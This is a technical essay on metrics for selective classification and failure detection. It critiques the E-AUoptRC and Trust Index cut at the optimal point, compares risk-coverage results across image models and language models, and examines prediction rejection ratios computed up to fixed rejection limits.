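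A user who always accepts at least 80% of cases would have no reason to prefer either classifier. But suppose that user finds a risk of 10% too high and raises the threshold until coverage falls to 72%. One classifier then makes no errors. The other still makes eight, and its risk rises to 11% because the stricter threshold has removed only correct predictions. A threshold would have to reject all of that classifier's other predictions before it could remove those eight errors.

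Real classifiers are rarely this bad, but some do fail among their most confident predictions. Galil and colleagues compare two image classifiers, EfficientNet-V2-XL and the vision transformer ViT-B/32-SAM. EfficientNet-V2-XL is more accurate overall, but it cannot guarantee a selective accuracy above 95% at any coverage. The transformer exceeds 95% at every coverage below 50%. E-AUoptRC leaves out coverages below 50% for any classifier that is right more than half the time.

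EfficientNet-V2-XL also scores better on the whole-range AURC, probably because its higher accuracy outweighs its poor confidence ranking. Scoring the whole curve can therefore miss the problem, even though it is visible in the curve itself. E-AUoptRC and the Trust Index exclude the relevant part of the curve from the calculation.

### Whether the reasons support this cut

If users never discard more than half of their data, an evaluator can ignore coverages below 0.5. That is a reasonable argument for a cut at 0.5, but Ao and colleagues cut at a, which equals 0.5 only for a classifier that is wrong half the time. For the Swin model, their band leaves out every rejection rate between 16% and 50%, and their argument doesn't justify excluding those rates. In the example with 100 predictions, a cut at 0.5 would separate the two classifiers, because their areas from 0.5 to full coverage are about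 0.065 and 0.030.

This difference grows with the classifier's accuracy. Galil and colleagues show the risk-coverage curve of a ResNet18, a small image network, on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy is about 95%, and its risk falls to about 0.5% when the system rejects the least confident 20% of images. Many users would like to keep 80% of the data at a tenth of the original error rate, but E-AUoptRC scores this classifier only at rejection rates up to 5%.

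The argument from calibration takes for granted something that a failure-detection metric should test. The Swin model's Trust Index suggests a risk of nearly 10% at the optimal point. More than half of the model's errors are among the predictions that Ao and colleagues regard as already highly trusted.

Geifman and colleagues, whose work supplied both the E-AURC and the optimal point, were worried about these predictions. They tracked a network's confidence scores during training on CIFAR-100 and measured the E-AURC separately for the 5,000 most confident and the 5,000 least confident images. The ranking of the least confident images improved throughout training, but the ranking of the most confident ones improved and then got worse, leaving the final network among the worst snapshots for those images. They proposed taking the confidence scores for such images from earlier snapshots. The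 network's accuracy is 71%, so a better ranking within its most confident half would change neither the E-AUoptRC nor the Trust Index.

The argument for comparing models where they make errors is also ambiguous. If "the region where errors occur" means positions in the ranking, most of the Swin model's errors fall below a. If it means coverages at which even a perfect ranking would leave some errors, the band from a to 1 is correct, but it is a strange choice for safety-critical use. At coverages above a, the system rejects fewer inputs than the classifier gets wrong, so some errors must get through however good the confidence score is.

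Many users start from a risk they can tolerate rather than a coverage level. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv let the user state a desired risk, and their algorithm finds a threshold that meets it with high probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the example of showing a medical diagnosis only when the model will be 95% accurate. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) sets a target of 90% accuracy on ImageNet and describes the ideal algorithm as issuing as many predictions as possible while meeting that target.

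Such targets can easily require a coverage below the optimal point, a. The risk at a is 1 − TI, and risk normally falls as coverage falls, so meeting a stricter target normally requires a lower coverage. There are exceptions because selective accuracy need not rise steadily with the threshold, as *A Gentle Introduction* points out. In the example with 100 predictions, the risk is 10% at 80% coverage but 9.1% at 88%, since the eight additional predictions are all correct. However, the errors accepted at the optimal point remain accepted at every higher coverage, so the risk at a coverage of a or more is never below a(1 − TI). For the Swin model, this lower bound is 8.4%, so a 5% target cannot be met anywhere in the band.

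*Selective classification using a robust meta-learning approach* (2022) shows that an accuracy target can require coverage far below the optimal point. It compares four methods on ImageNet, all with an accuracy of about 75% at full coverage. Their accuracy is 82% to 83% at 80% coverage, but it passes 90% only when coverage falls to about 50%, and 95% only when coverage falls to about 40%. A user who needs 95% accuracy would therefore run any of these classifiers at roughly half the coverage at which E-AUoptRC begins. That user would discard more than half of the data, which Ao and colleagues consider unlikely.

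The cut suits users who are limited by how many cases people can review, if that number is smaller than the number of errors. For example, if a classifier is wrong 15% of the time and a call centre can check 5% of its automatic answers, the call centre will run at a coverage of 0.95. The band from 0.85 to 1 includes that setting, but most of the band consists of settings that require more checking than the call centre can do.

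### A band that differs from model to model

Ao and colleagues wanted to compare models of different accuracy fairly, but their cut means that those models are evaluated over different ranges of rejection rates. They score a model with 72% accuracy at rejection rates up to 28% and one with 84% accuracy at rates up to 16%. Nobody choosing between the two for one job would run them over different ranges just because their accuracies differ.

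The band also shrinks to nothing as accuracy approaches 1, and the E-AUoptRC shrinks with it. If the confidence score is pure noise, the expected excess area between a and 1 is

E-AUoptRC of a random ranking = −a ln a − a(1 − a)

For an accurate classifier, a useless ranking scores about (1 − a)²/2, where a is the accuracy, so halving the error rate cuts the score to roughly a quarter. The score is 0.040 at 70% accuracy, 0.0048 at 90% and 0.0012 at 95%. Between 70% and 90% accuracy it improves by a factor of eight, while the E-AURC improves by a factor of only 2.6.

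A classifier with 95% accuracy and random confidence scores would therefore have a better E-AUoptRC than any model in Ao and colleagues' main results, where the lowest value is 0.0064. Its Trust Index would be 0.95, also better than their highest, 0.906. The high index is defensible, since they intend it to reflect accuracy as well as failure detection, and a classifier that is right 95% of the time is useful. E-AUoptRC is harder to defend as a measure of failure detection, because random confidence scores can get the best value without detecting failures.

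Subtracting the perfect curve helps in some cases. Galil and colleagues imagine two models that predict stock prices. One is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. The other is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong, so an investor can reject every bad prediction. They calculate that AURC does not show the second model's advantage. E-AUoptRC shows it, at 0 for the second model and 0.0012 for the first, and so does the Trust Index, at 1 and 0.95. But 0.0012 is a very small gap between a model with perfect failure detection and one with none.

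For an application with a known range of coverages, Galil and colleagues suggest the simpler solution of averaging the risk over that range. Every model is then evaluated at the same rejection rates, because the range depends on the application rather than on the model's accuracy.

### A conflicting definition

The name E-AUoptRC now refers to two different areas. Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, use it as one of nine metrics for a classifier that labels sentences as simple or complex in several languages. They describe it as the area under the risk-coverage curve up to the model's accuracy, and the formula in their appendix integrates the risk from 0 to a coverage c*. Ao and colleagues leave out this range. Khallaf and Sharoff also expand the E as "expected" rather than "excess", and they credit the metric to Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 paper, although they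 credit the Trust Index to Ao and colleagues.

Ao and colleagues may have contributed to the confusion. Their abstract recommends evaluating partial coverage "excluding the most uncertain samples", which sounds like the range from 0 to a, but their definition and plots use the range from a to 1, in which the system accepts more and more of the uncertain samples.

The two areas weight errors differently. In the reversed version, an error at position t has a weight of ln(a/t) if t is below a and no weight otherwise, so the most confident errors count most. For the two classifiers with 100 predictions, the reversed area is about 0.260 with errors at ranks 1 to 8 and 0.005 with errors at ranks 73 to 80. Ao and colleagues' version is 0.0034 for both.

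Khallaf and Sharoff also change the end point. Because their classes are unbalanced, they set c* using the macro-F1 score, which weights the rare and common classes equally. For English, the macro-F1 is 0.86, but the recalls they report imply an accuracy of about 0.89, so even a perfect ranking would reject some correct predictions at c*. Elsewhere, they say c* is often about 0.50.

Their published values are clearly not those of Ao and colleagues' metric. They report 0.14 for the softmax score on English sentences, but at an accuracy of 0.89 the area from a to 1 cannot exceed 0.007 under any ranking. The value is also hard to reconcile with their own formula. An area of 0.14 over coverages up to 0.86 means an average risk of about 16%, higher than the classifier's overall error rate of about 11%, even though the same confidence score has a failure AUROC of 0.70.

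Khallaf and Sharoff also find only a weak correlation between E-AUoptRC and the Trust Index, with Kendall's τ (a rank correlation from −1 to 1) between −0.07 and −0.38 in the five languages. Under Ao and colleagues' definitions, the relationship should be much stronger, since the area is close to a triangle whose height is 1 − TI. This result is therefore not evidence that the original two metrics disagree. Readers should check the limits of the integral before comparing E-AUoptRC values from different papers.

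## How the cut changes the ranking of models, and what it hides

Ao and colleagues tested their two metrics in three experiments, and in each one the cut at the optimal point changed which model ranked first. They ran seven networks with published weights on 25,000 ImageNet photographs and four smaller networks on CIFAR-100. In the third experiment, they compared five training losses on one architecture, ResNet50, using Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

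The models with the best AURC are ViT (a vision transformer), VGG13 (an older convolutional network) and the ResNet50 trained with ordinary cross-entropy. Those with the best E-AUoptRC are ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network), VGG19 and the ResNet50 trained with label smoothing, which trains the network to give the right label a probability slightly below 1. DenseNet121 and EfficientNet also swap places at the bottom of the ImageNet ranking. The areas in the table are in thousandths.

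| Dataset | Model or loss | Accuracy | AURC | E-AURC | E-AUoptRC | Trust Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ViT | 83.26% | 40.20 | 25.34 | 6.45 | 0.906 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt | 83.46% | 56.62 | 42.13 | 6.38 | 0.906 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet121 | 71.84% | 93.12 | 49.13 | 15.13 | 0.856 |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet | 75.57% | 108.34 | 75.71 | 14.81 | 0.847 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG13 | 74.31% | 75.22 | 38.96 | 12.49 | 0.873 |
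| CIFAR-100 | VGG19 | 73.69% | 83.38 | 45.25 | 11.77 | 0.886 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Cross-entropy | 64.82% | 128.71 | 57.94 | 22.13 | 0.821 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Label smoothing | 65.46% | 131.54 | 63.51 | 21.98 | 0.824 |

The three experiments contain 37 pairs of models tested on the same dataset. AURC and E-AUoptRC rank five of these pairs differently: the four in the table and the pair of Swin and ConvNeXt.

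Ao and colleagues see these changes as corrections. They think ViT and ConvNeXt should have close scores because their curves nearly overlap from a coverage of 0.84 upwards, and that VGG13 and VGG19 should too because theirs overlap between 0.74 and 0.9. They conclude that E-AUoptRC "more accurately reflects real differences in failure detection performance" than the other metrics. The experiments do show that the range matters, but they can't show which range is right, because an area measured from a to 1 is bound to match how the curves look over that range.

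The two cut metrics don't always agree either. DenseNet has a better Trust Index than EfficientNet but a worse E-AUoptRC, the area that the Trust Index is supposed to mimic.

### How much of the area the cut removes

In every case, the cut discards most of what E-AURC measures. The discarded part is the excess area below the optimal point, which equals E-AURC minus E-AUoptRC. It makes up between 66% (MobileNetV2) and 86% (CrossViT) of the whole for the eleven models on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, and between 62% and 65% for the five losses on Tiny-ImageNet.

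Leaving out coverages below the optimal point can hide a difference between models. ViT's and ConvNeXt's areas above that point differ by about 1%, but below it the excess area is 0.019 for ViT and 0.036 for ConvNeXt. A perfect ranking has no risk below the optimal point, so dividing each excess area by the model's accuracy gives the average risk at those coverages, which is 2.3% for ViT and 4.3% for ConvNeXt.

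Ao and colleagues attribute the gap of 0.017 between ConvNeXt and ViT to "very low coverage levels" that few applications use. Their published values make this explanation either hard to believe or alarming. If the whole gap came from coverages below 10%, ConvNeXt's average risk there would be at least 17%, which is no better than its error rate on all images. Its most confident predictions would then be about as unreliable as predictions picked at random. If the gap is instead spread over coverages up to 50%, ConvNeXt is on average 3.4 percentage points riskier than ViT across that range, and a user who automates half of the cases would notice. The published plot starts at 50% coverage, so it leaves out the coverages where the gap would arise in either case.

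### Correcting for the width of the band

A more accurate model has a narrower band. One way to correct for this is to divide E-AUoptRC by the band's width, 1 − a, which gives the average excess risk over the band. Ao and colleagues do not make this calculation or the others in the next table, but all the results can be derived from the values they published.

| Model or loss | Average risk below the optimal point | E-AUoptRC (thousandths) | E-AUoptRC ÷ (1 − a) (thousandths) | Average risk over shared coverages |
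|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 2.3% | 6.45 | 38.5 | 12.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 4.3% | 6.38 | 38.6 | 12.6% |
| DenseNet121 | 4.7% | 15.13 | 53.7 | about 22% |
| EfficientNet | 8.1% | 14.81 | 60.6 | 19.4% |
| VGG13 | 3.6% | 12.49 | 48.6 | 19.0% |
| VGG19 | 4.5% | 11.77 | 44.7 | 19.1% |
| Cross-entropy | 5.5% | 22.13 | 62.9 | 26.6% |
| Label smoothing | 6.3% | 21.98 | 63.6 | 26.1% |

VGG19 stays ahead of VGG13, at 44.7 against 48.6. DenseNet moves back ahead of EfficientNet, and cross-entropy moves back ahead of label smoothing. ViT and ConvNeXt tie, and ConvNeXt stays ahead of Swin, at 38.6 against 41.8. So of the three changes of first place, only the one on CIFAR-100 reflects a difference in failure detection.

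Dividing by the width removes only part of the effect of accuracy, because the area that random confidence scores give shrinks roughly with the square of the width. A stricter correction divides E-AUoptRC by the area that random confidence scores would give the same classifier, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than random. The verdicts stay the same under this correction, which gives 0.38 for VGG19 and 0.42 for VGG13; 0.43 for DenseNet and 0.55 for EfficientNet; 0.42 for cross-entropy and 0.43 for label smoothing; and 0.49 for ViT and 0.50 for ConvNeXt.

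Someone choosing a model to deploy instead needs to know how many errors get through at a given rejection rate. The last column gives each model's ordinary selective risk, averaged over the same coverages for both models in a pair, from the higher of their two accuracies up to 1. In all four pairs the more accurate model has the lower average risk. EfficientNet lets through clearly fewer errors than DenseNet at these coverages, even though it ranks its errors less well. Someone who never rejects more than a quarter of the images should therefore choose EfficientNet. This matches the ranking by E-AUoptRC, but the reason is EfficientNet's higher accuracy.

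The lead disappears for the VGG networks. VGG19 ranks its errors better, but VGG13 makes fewer errors, and the two effects nearly cancel, which explains why the curves overlap. The published figures also imply that the curves cross at least twice, so no single number could describe this pair well. VGG13 has the lower risk at full coverage (25.7% against 26.3%), VGG19 has the lower risk at a coverage of 0.74, and VGG13 has the lower average risk below 0.74.

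E-AUoptRC is therefore less suitable than a normalised area for comparing confidence scores, and less suitable than plain risk over a shared range for choosing a model.

### How large the differences are

Ao and colleagues report no error bars and tested only one set of weights for each architecture or loss, so a difference between two architectures could come from variation between training runs.

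Sampling error could explain some of the differences. The Tiny-ImageNet test set is a tenth of the data, roughly 10,000 images, and the system accepts about 6,500 of them at the optimal point. A Trust Index of 0.82 on 6,500 images has a standard error of about 0.005, while label smoothing leads cross-entropy by only 0.003. The gap between the VGG networks, 0.013, is about twice its standard error if their mistakes are independent. The evidence for that gap is probably somewhat stronger than this suggests, because both networks classified the same images. The difference in AURC between ViT and ConvNeXt is much too large for sampling error to explain.

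### Cut metrics and accuracy

The most accurate model does not always have the highest Trust Index, which is the argument that the index adds something to accuracy. Swin is the most accurate of the ImageNet models but only fourth by Trust Index, and VGG13 is more accurate than VGG19 but has the lower index. Such exceptions are rare, though. E-AUoptRC puts 34 of the 37 pairs in the same order as accuracy does, compared with 33 for AURC and 32 for E-AURC, so the whole-range metrics differ from accuracy slightly more often.

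On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy, E-AUoptRC and the Trust Index rank the five losses in the same order: label smoothing, cross-entropy, margin-based label smoothing, sample-dependent focal loss and focal loss. Ao and colleagues write that only their two metrics capture label smoothing's advantage at coverages from 0.65 to 1, but accuracy, which they list in the same table, also captures it. Dividing E-AUoptRC by the width of the band puts the losses in the same order as AURC and E-AURC do, with cross-entropy first.

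The same experiment tests whether the Trust Index reflects calibration. Margin-based label smoothing has by far the lowest calibration error, at 1.87%, but ranks third by Trust Index, behind cross-entropy, which ranks second despite having the highest error, at 3.76%. Measuring calibration only on the predictions accepted at the optimal point gives a similar result, with errors of 0.92% for margin-based label smoothing and 4.25% for cross-entropy. Five models is a very small sample, but they show no sign that a high index goes with good calibration.

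### Correlations between metrics

Khallaf and Sharoff compared metrics more broadly. They ranked their sentence classifier's predictions with ten confidence scores (they report nine in the text). For each of five languages, they computed Kendall's τ between pairs of metrics, using about 50 values per metric from all the scores and all five cross-validation folds.

Higher is better for only some of these metrics, so a correlation's sign can't be interpreted without knowing which direction is better for each metric. Khallaf and Sharoff describe RC-AUC, the area under the whole risk-coverage curve, as lower-is-better, but the values they report cannot be average risks. The worst possible ranking puts every error first, which gives a classifier with error rate e an area of e(1 − ln e). Their English classifier is wrong about 11% of the time, so its area could not exceed about 0.34, yet they report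 values from 0.81 to 0.94. These look like average accuracies, for which higher is better. The positive correlation between RC-AUC and the failure AUROC is consistent with this interpretation.

| Pair of metrics | Sign expected if they agree | Kendall's τ in the five languages |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised RC-AUC and failure AUROC | + | 0.57 to 0.80 |
| RC-AUC and failure AUROC | + | 0.32 to 0.55 |
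| RC-AUC and Trust Index | + | 0.23 to 0.55 |
| Failure AUROC and Trust Index | + | 0.16 to 0.44 |
| Failure AUROC and F1 at 95% coverage | + | 0.01 to 0.34 |
| E-AUoptRC and failure AUROC | − | −0.23 to −0.45 |
| E-AUoptRC and RC-AUC | − | −0.08 to −0.40 |

On this reading, every pair in the table agrees in direction, but only one agrees strongly. Normalised RC-AUC rescales the area so that a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Like the failure AUROC, it measures the whole ranking and largely removes the effect of accuracy.

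The orientation also affects the choice of method. Isolation forest, an outlier detector, has the lowest RC-AUC in every language. Khallaf and Sharoff mark this as the best score, though it is the worst if RC-AUC is an accuracy area. But its failure AUROC is among the highest in every language, so one of its scores is probably wrong, and changing the orientation doesn't explain which.

The two E-AUoptRC rows are weak evidence about Ao and colleagues' metric, because Khallaf and Sharoff use the name for the reversed area. The values are odd even for that area, which gives the most confident errors the most weight. Local outlier factor, which measures how isolated an input is among the training data, has the best E-AUoptRC in Arabic and Hindi, even though it barely separates errors from correct predictions there (failure AUROC of 0.58 and 0.54).

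The row for 95% coverage is more informative. In English the correlation is 0.01, so how well a score ranks errors overall barely helps predict the F1 score after the system rejects 5% of sentences. That 5% is 17 of the about 350 English sentences in a fold. All ten scores share one classifier in each fold, and removing 17 sentences can't change its F1 much. The average F1 at 95% coverage lies between 0.85 and 0.88 for all ten scores, while the standard deviation across folds for a single score is as high as 0.022. The evaluation therefore mostly measures the classifier when coverage is close to full, as in the image experiments.

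### Label smoothing at low coverage

Label smoothing is the best test of the cut because other researchers have studied its effect on the rest of the curve. Ordinary training sets the target to 1 for the right class and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing takes a small share α from the right class and spreads it evenly over all K classes. With α = 0.1 and a thousand classes, the target is 0.9001 for the right class and 0.0001 for each of the others.

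Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification and How to Fix It*, compared networks trained with and without label smoothing across a range of tasks and architectures. Label smoothing was slightly better at high coverage, where its higher accuracy helps, but got worse as coverage fell. On ImageNet, a user who tolerated a risk of only 1% could accept almost none of the smoothed networks' predictions.

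This is consistent with what Ao and colleagues measured. In both papers, the smoothed network has the lower risk near full coverage. The published areas on Tiny-ImageNet also suggest that the risk curves cross, since the average risk below the optimal point is 6.3% with label smoothing and 5.5% without it. The two papers differ over which part of the curve to score. Ao and colleagues call coverages from 0.65 to 1 "the likely operating range", and within that range label smoothing is harmless or mildly useful. Someone who needs a low risk would conclude from the same two networks that label smoothing is harmful.

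Xia and colleagues explain the damage through the gradients of the training loss. A network gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Written in terms of the logits, label smoothing adds one term to the cross-entropy loss:

added term = α × (logit of the right class − average logit)

Training reduces this term, so it pushes the right class's logit down with a force of α(1 − 1/K) and pushes every other logit up with a force of α/K. If the network's top class is the right one, the top logit gets the downward push. If the top class is wrong, the top logit gets the slight upward push instead. For an input on which the network is right with probability p, the average downward push on the top logit is

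α(p − 1/K)

With α = 0.1 and a thousand classes, that is 0.099 for an easy input with p = 0.99 and 0.050 for a hard one with p = 0.5. Label smoothing therefore lowers the network's confidence most on the inputs where confidence is justified. This removes much of the confidence gap between easy and hard inputs, and more errors end up among the easy inputs near the top of the ranking.

In *MaxSup*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed the same loss and also concluded that label smoothing makes networks overconfident on inputs they misclassify.

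The gradients alone do not prove that the ranking must change. A network that fitted the smoothed targets perfectly would give its top class a probability of (1 − α)p + α/K, which still rises with p, so smoothing would not worsen its ranking. The harm comes from how real networks learn from limited data, and the evidence for it is experimental.

Label smoothing may also explain the ImageNet results. Xia and colleagues list EfficientNet, Swin and ConvNeXt among the architectures whose usual training includes it, and they found no confirmation that ViT's does. The areas below the optimal point fit this pattern. ViT has an average risk of 2.3% there, while Swin and ConvNeXt, with almost the same accuracy, have 4.1% and 4.3%. EfficientNet has 8.1%, far above the less accurate DenseNet. This explanation is an inference, because weights for one architecture can come from several training recipes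 and Ao and colleagues do not describe the weights they downloaded. If it is correct, the cut hid a side effect of training in the comparison that Ao and colleagues use to recommend the cut.

### A confidence score that runs backwards

The most extreme recent failure comes from language models. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, gave 20 models 524 questions on tasks such as learning, attention and social reasoning. Each model also had to mark every answer as "keep" or "withdraw", and as "bet" or "no bet". The two marks together give four levels of confidence.

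DeepSeek-R1 answered 85.3% of the questions correctly. It chose to keep 95 of its answers, and only 24 of those were right. Of the 429 it withdrew, 98.6% were right. Its failure AUROC is 0.031, close to a complete inversion, and its accuracy falls as the system rejects more:

| Coverage | 100% | 80% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's accuracy | 85.3% | 81.7% | 79.3% | 71.0% | 55.1% | 11.3% |

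An evaluator who never rejected more than 20% of answers would see accuracy fall by 3.6 percentage points. That would be suspicious, since rejecting uncertain answers should raise accuracy. But the evaluator couldn't tell from this fall that the most confident tenth of the answers is nearly all wrong.

E-AUoptRC conveys even less. By a coverage of 80% the system has already accepted all 77 of the model's errors, so between the optimal point and full coverage the ranking is as bad as any ranking can be. For a completely inverted ranking, with accuracy above one half,

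E-AUoptRC = −ln a − (1 − a)

The area for the inverted ranking is exactly 1/a times the area for random confidence scores, where a is the model's accuracy. At 85.3% accuracy, the two areas are 0.0120 and 0.0102. The metric hardly separates a harmful confidence score from a useless one, and it separates them less as accuracy rises.

On ImageNet, DenseNet's confidence score catches about 63% of the model's errors at its optimal point, while DeepSeek-R1's catches none. Yet DenseNet has the worse E-AUoptRC, at 0.0151. The whole-range AURC ranks the two correctly, with 0.093 for DenseNet and roughly 0.4 for DeepSeek-R1 (interpolating between the coverages in the table). The Trust Index also ranks them correctly, with 0.856 for DenseNet and 0.83 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's Trust Index is below the model's own accuracy, which always means that the confidence score is worse than random at that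 point, but an evaluator has to compare the two numbers to see this.

The figure of 11.3% may depend on how Cacioli ordered tied answers, which he doesn't report. With only four confidence levels, many answers have the same score, and the most confident tenth is about 52 answers taken from a tied group of at least some dozens. The results for Gemma 3 1B, a small model in the same study, suggest that the order matters, because its accuracy rises by 12.6 points at 50% coverage although its failure AUROC is slightly below chance. The poor accuracy of 25.3% on the answers that DeepSeek-R1 kept doesn't depend on ties.

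The overall numbers may also make the inversion look more widespread than it is. Cacioli reports DeepSeek-R1's failure AUROC for only two of the six groups of tasks. It is 0 on the 72 questions about prospective regulation, where every wrong answer had higher confidence than every right one, and 0.504, about chance, on the metacognition questions. He also warns that the results apply to these keep-or-withdraw and bet questions. Asking for confidence differently might give a different curve for the same model.

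### Crossings between working models

Curves also cross when neither confidence score is broken. At full coverage, Gemini 3 Flash is the most accurate of the 20 models, with 95.0% compared with 92.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. At 80% coverage, Sonnet leads by 96.6% to 95.4%. At 50% coverage, when the system accepts only half of the answers, Sonnet leads by 97.7% to 94.6%, and Gemini 3 Flash falls to eighth place.

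Sonnet makes about 38 errors on the full set and 6 on its more confident half, while Gemini 3 Flash makes about 26 and 14. These counts are small and the caveat about ties applies here too, but the pattern is the same as with ViT and Swin. The model with fewer errors on the full set has the less useful confidence score, so its lead disappears as the system rejects more answers.

The band above the optimal point covers only the first 5% of rejections for Gemini 3 Flash and the first 7.3% for Sonnet. By 80% coverage the leading model has changed, but an area computed only over that band may not show this. Reporting a few points on the curve would. *ShiftGuard*, for example, reports selective risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage alongside the AURC, so a reader can see roughly where two models change places and decide whether that coverage matters for the job.

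## Areas limited to a fixed rejection rate

An evaluator can also cut every model's curve at the same rejection rate instead of at each model's own accuracy. Several papers on language models do this with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which they measure only up to a rejection rate of 50% or 75%. This compares all models over the same range of rejection rates, but the evaluator has to choose where the range ends.

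### How the ratio works

Translations and summaries are rarely completely right or wrong, so researchers grade them on a scale. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024), Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues compare uncertainty scores (confidence scores with the sign reversed) on question answering, translation and summarization. For many of these tasks, they grade outputs with AlignScore, which uses a language model to check whether an output agrees with a reference text.

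The PRR compares three curves, each showing the average quality of the remaining outputs as the rejection rate rises. For the uncertainty curve, the system rejects the most uncertain outputs first. For the random curve, it rejects outputs at random, so the expected quality stays level at the overall average. For the perfect curve, it rejects the worst outputs first. The PRR is then a ratio of areas:

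PRR = (area under uncertainty curve − area under random curve) / (area under perfect curve − area under random curve)

Random rejection scores 0 and perfect rejection scores 1. A score that tends to reject the good outputs first gets a negative value.

If every output is either right or wrong, average quality is one minus selective risk, and the ratio depends only on the AURC and the accuracy a:

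PRR = [(1 − a) − AURC] / (−a ln a) = 1 − E-AURC / (−a ln a)

The PRR removes the E-AURC's remaining dependence on accuracy, because the E-AURC of pure noise is −a ln a. For the ten predictions with errors at ranks 3, 8 and 10, the PRR is (0.300 − 0.187)/(0.300 − 0.065), or about 0.48.

The PRR also works where there is no optimal point. Suppose four translations have grades of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Rejecting the worst first raises the average grade from 0.65 to 0.77, then to 0.85 and 0.9. No step rejects all the errors and nothing else, so an evaluator who wants to use only part of this curve needs another rule, such as a fixed rejection rate.

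The restricted PRR uses the same formula but measures all three areas only up to the chosen limit. If c₀ is the lowest coverage scored (0.5 for a limit of 50% rejection), the denominator for right-or-wrong outputs becomes

−a ln a − c₀(1 − a), for c₀ ≤ a

At 80% accuracy, limiting the rejection rate to 50% reduces the denominator, the area between perfect and random rejection, from 0.179 to 0.079. More than half of that area therefore lies beyond the limit.

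### Where the limits come from

Vashurin and colleagues define the PRR without limiting the rejection rate. "PRR 50%" appears only in the captions of their detailed results tables, which the charts in the main text summarize. A reader who relies on the definition would think those charts cover the whole curve. The paper gives no reason for stopping at 50% and does not compare the restricted rankings with unrestricted ones.

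Later papers do give reasons for their cutoffs, but the reasons differ. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026) uses the first 50% of the curve because rejecting more than half of the outputs is "typically impractical", and credits the LM-Polygraph paper for the practice. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) also stops at 50%, but to prevent heavy rejection from artificially inflating the quality measure. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) stops at 75% because rejecting 100% of outputs is impractical. That is a reason to stop before 100%, but it would support 60% or 90% equally well.

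Preslav Nakov and Maxim Panov co-authored all four of these papers, so they are not independent evidence that researchers have settled on a limit. Other groups use different measures. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) tests whether uncertainty scores can detect wrong calls to software tools, and its main metric is the failure AUROC over the whole ranking.

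The argument that high rejection rates are impractical depends on how accurate the model is. In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, Mistral 7B solves 38% of the grade-school maths problems. Even with a perfect confidence ranking, rejecting half of its answers would raise accuracy only to 76% (0.38/0.5). Anyone who needs 80% accuracy from this model must therefore reject more than half. They would probably do better with another model, but if they keep this one, the part of the curve they need lies beyond the 50% limit.

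A 50% limit would not suit some of Goloburda and colleagues' tests. In one test, half the questions are clear and half are deliberately ambiguous, and the only correct response to an ambiguous question is to ask for clarification. A model that never asked would be wrong at least half the time, so even with a perfect ranking, removing all its errors would mean rejecting at least half its responses. Goloburda and colleagues don't make this argument, but it is a better reason for a 75% limit than the one they give.

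Piatrashyn and colleagues are partly right to worry about inflated quality. If a method makes no errors among its most confident outputs, it matches the perfect ranking there, and including that region moves its PRR towards 1. But this increase is deserved, because a method with high-confidence errors gets no such increase, and the PRR already compares each method with random rejection.

Sampling error is a stronger reason for a limit. The LM-Polygraph benchmark uses at most 2,000 outputs for most tasks, so at most 1,000 remain at 50% rejection and 100 at 95%. If a tenth of the remaining outputs are wrong, the standard error of the measured risk is about one percentage point with 1,000 outputs and three with 100.

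### Moving the limit from 50% to 75%

The two rankings of ten predictions used earlier, which have the same accuracy and failure AUROC, show how much can depend on the limit.

| Highest rejection rate scored | PRR, errors at ranks 3, 8, 10 | PRR, errors at ranks 6, 7, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (the optimal point) | 0.52 | −0.17 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| 75% | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| No limit | 0.48 | 0.65 |

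With a rejection limit of 50%, the scored coverages are 0.5, 0.6, and so on up to 1. Over these six coverages, the selective risks add up to 1.282 for the ranking with errors at 3, 8 and 10 and to 1.461 for the other ranking. Random rejection gives 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 and perfect rejection gives 0.647. The PRRs of the two rankings are therefore (1.8 − 1.282)/(1.8 − 0.647) = 0.45 and (1.8 − 1.461)/(1.8 − 0.647) = 0.29, respectively.

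Raising the limit to 75% adds the coverages of 0.4 and 0.3. The range ends at 70% rejection because ten predictions allow only steps of 10%. At these two coverages, the ranking with an error at rank 3 has risks of 1/4 and 1/3, while the other has zero risk. The added risk of 0.583 is larger than its earlier lead of 0.179, so the order of the two rankings reverses.

Limiting the rejection rate caps the weight of confident errors, as the cut at the optimal point does. The cap is ln 2 (0.69) for a 50% limit and ln 4 (1.39) for a 75% limit. An error at t = 0.01 counts about 44 times as much as one at t = 0.9 over the whole curve, but only about 7 times as much under the 50% limit and 13 times under the 75% limit.

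The limit also affects coarse scores. One method in the benchmark samples several answers to a question and counts how many different meanings they have. If 60% of questions produce a single meaning, the method cannot rank them against each other, and its expected quality stops rising beyond 40% rejection. A limit of 75% includes much more of that flat stretch than a limit of 50%.

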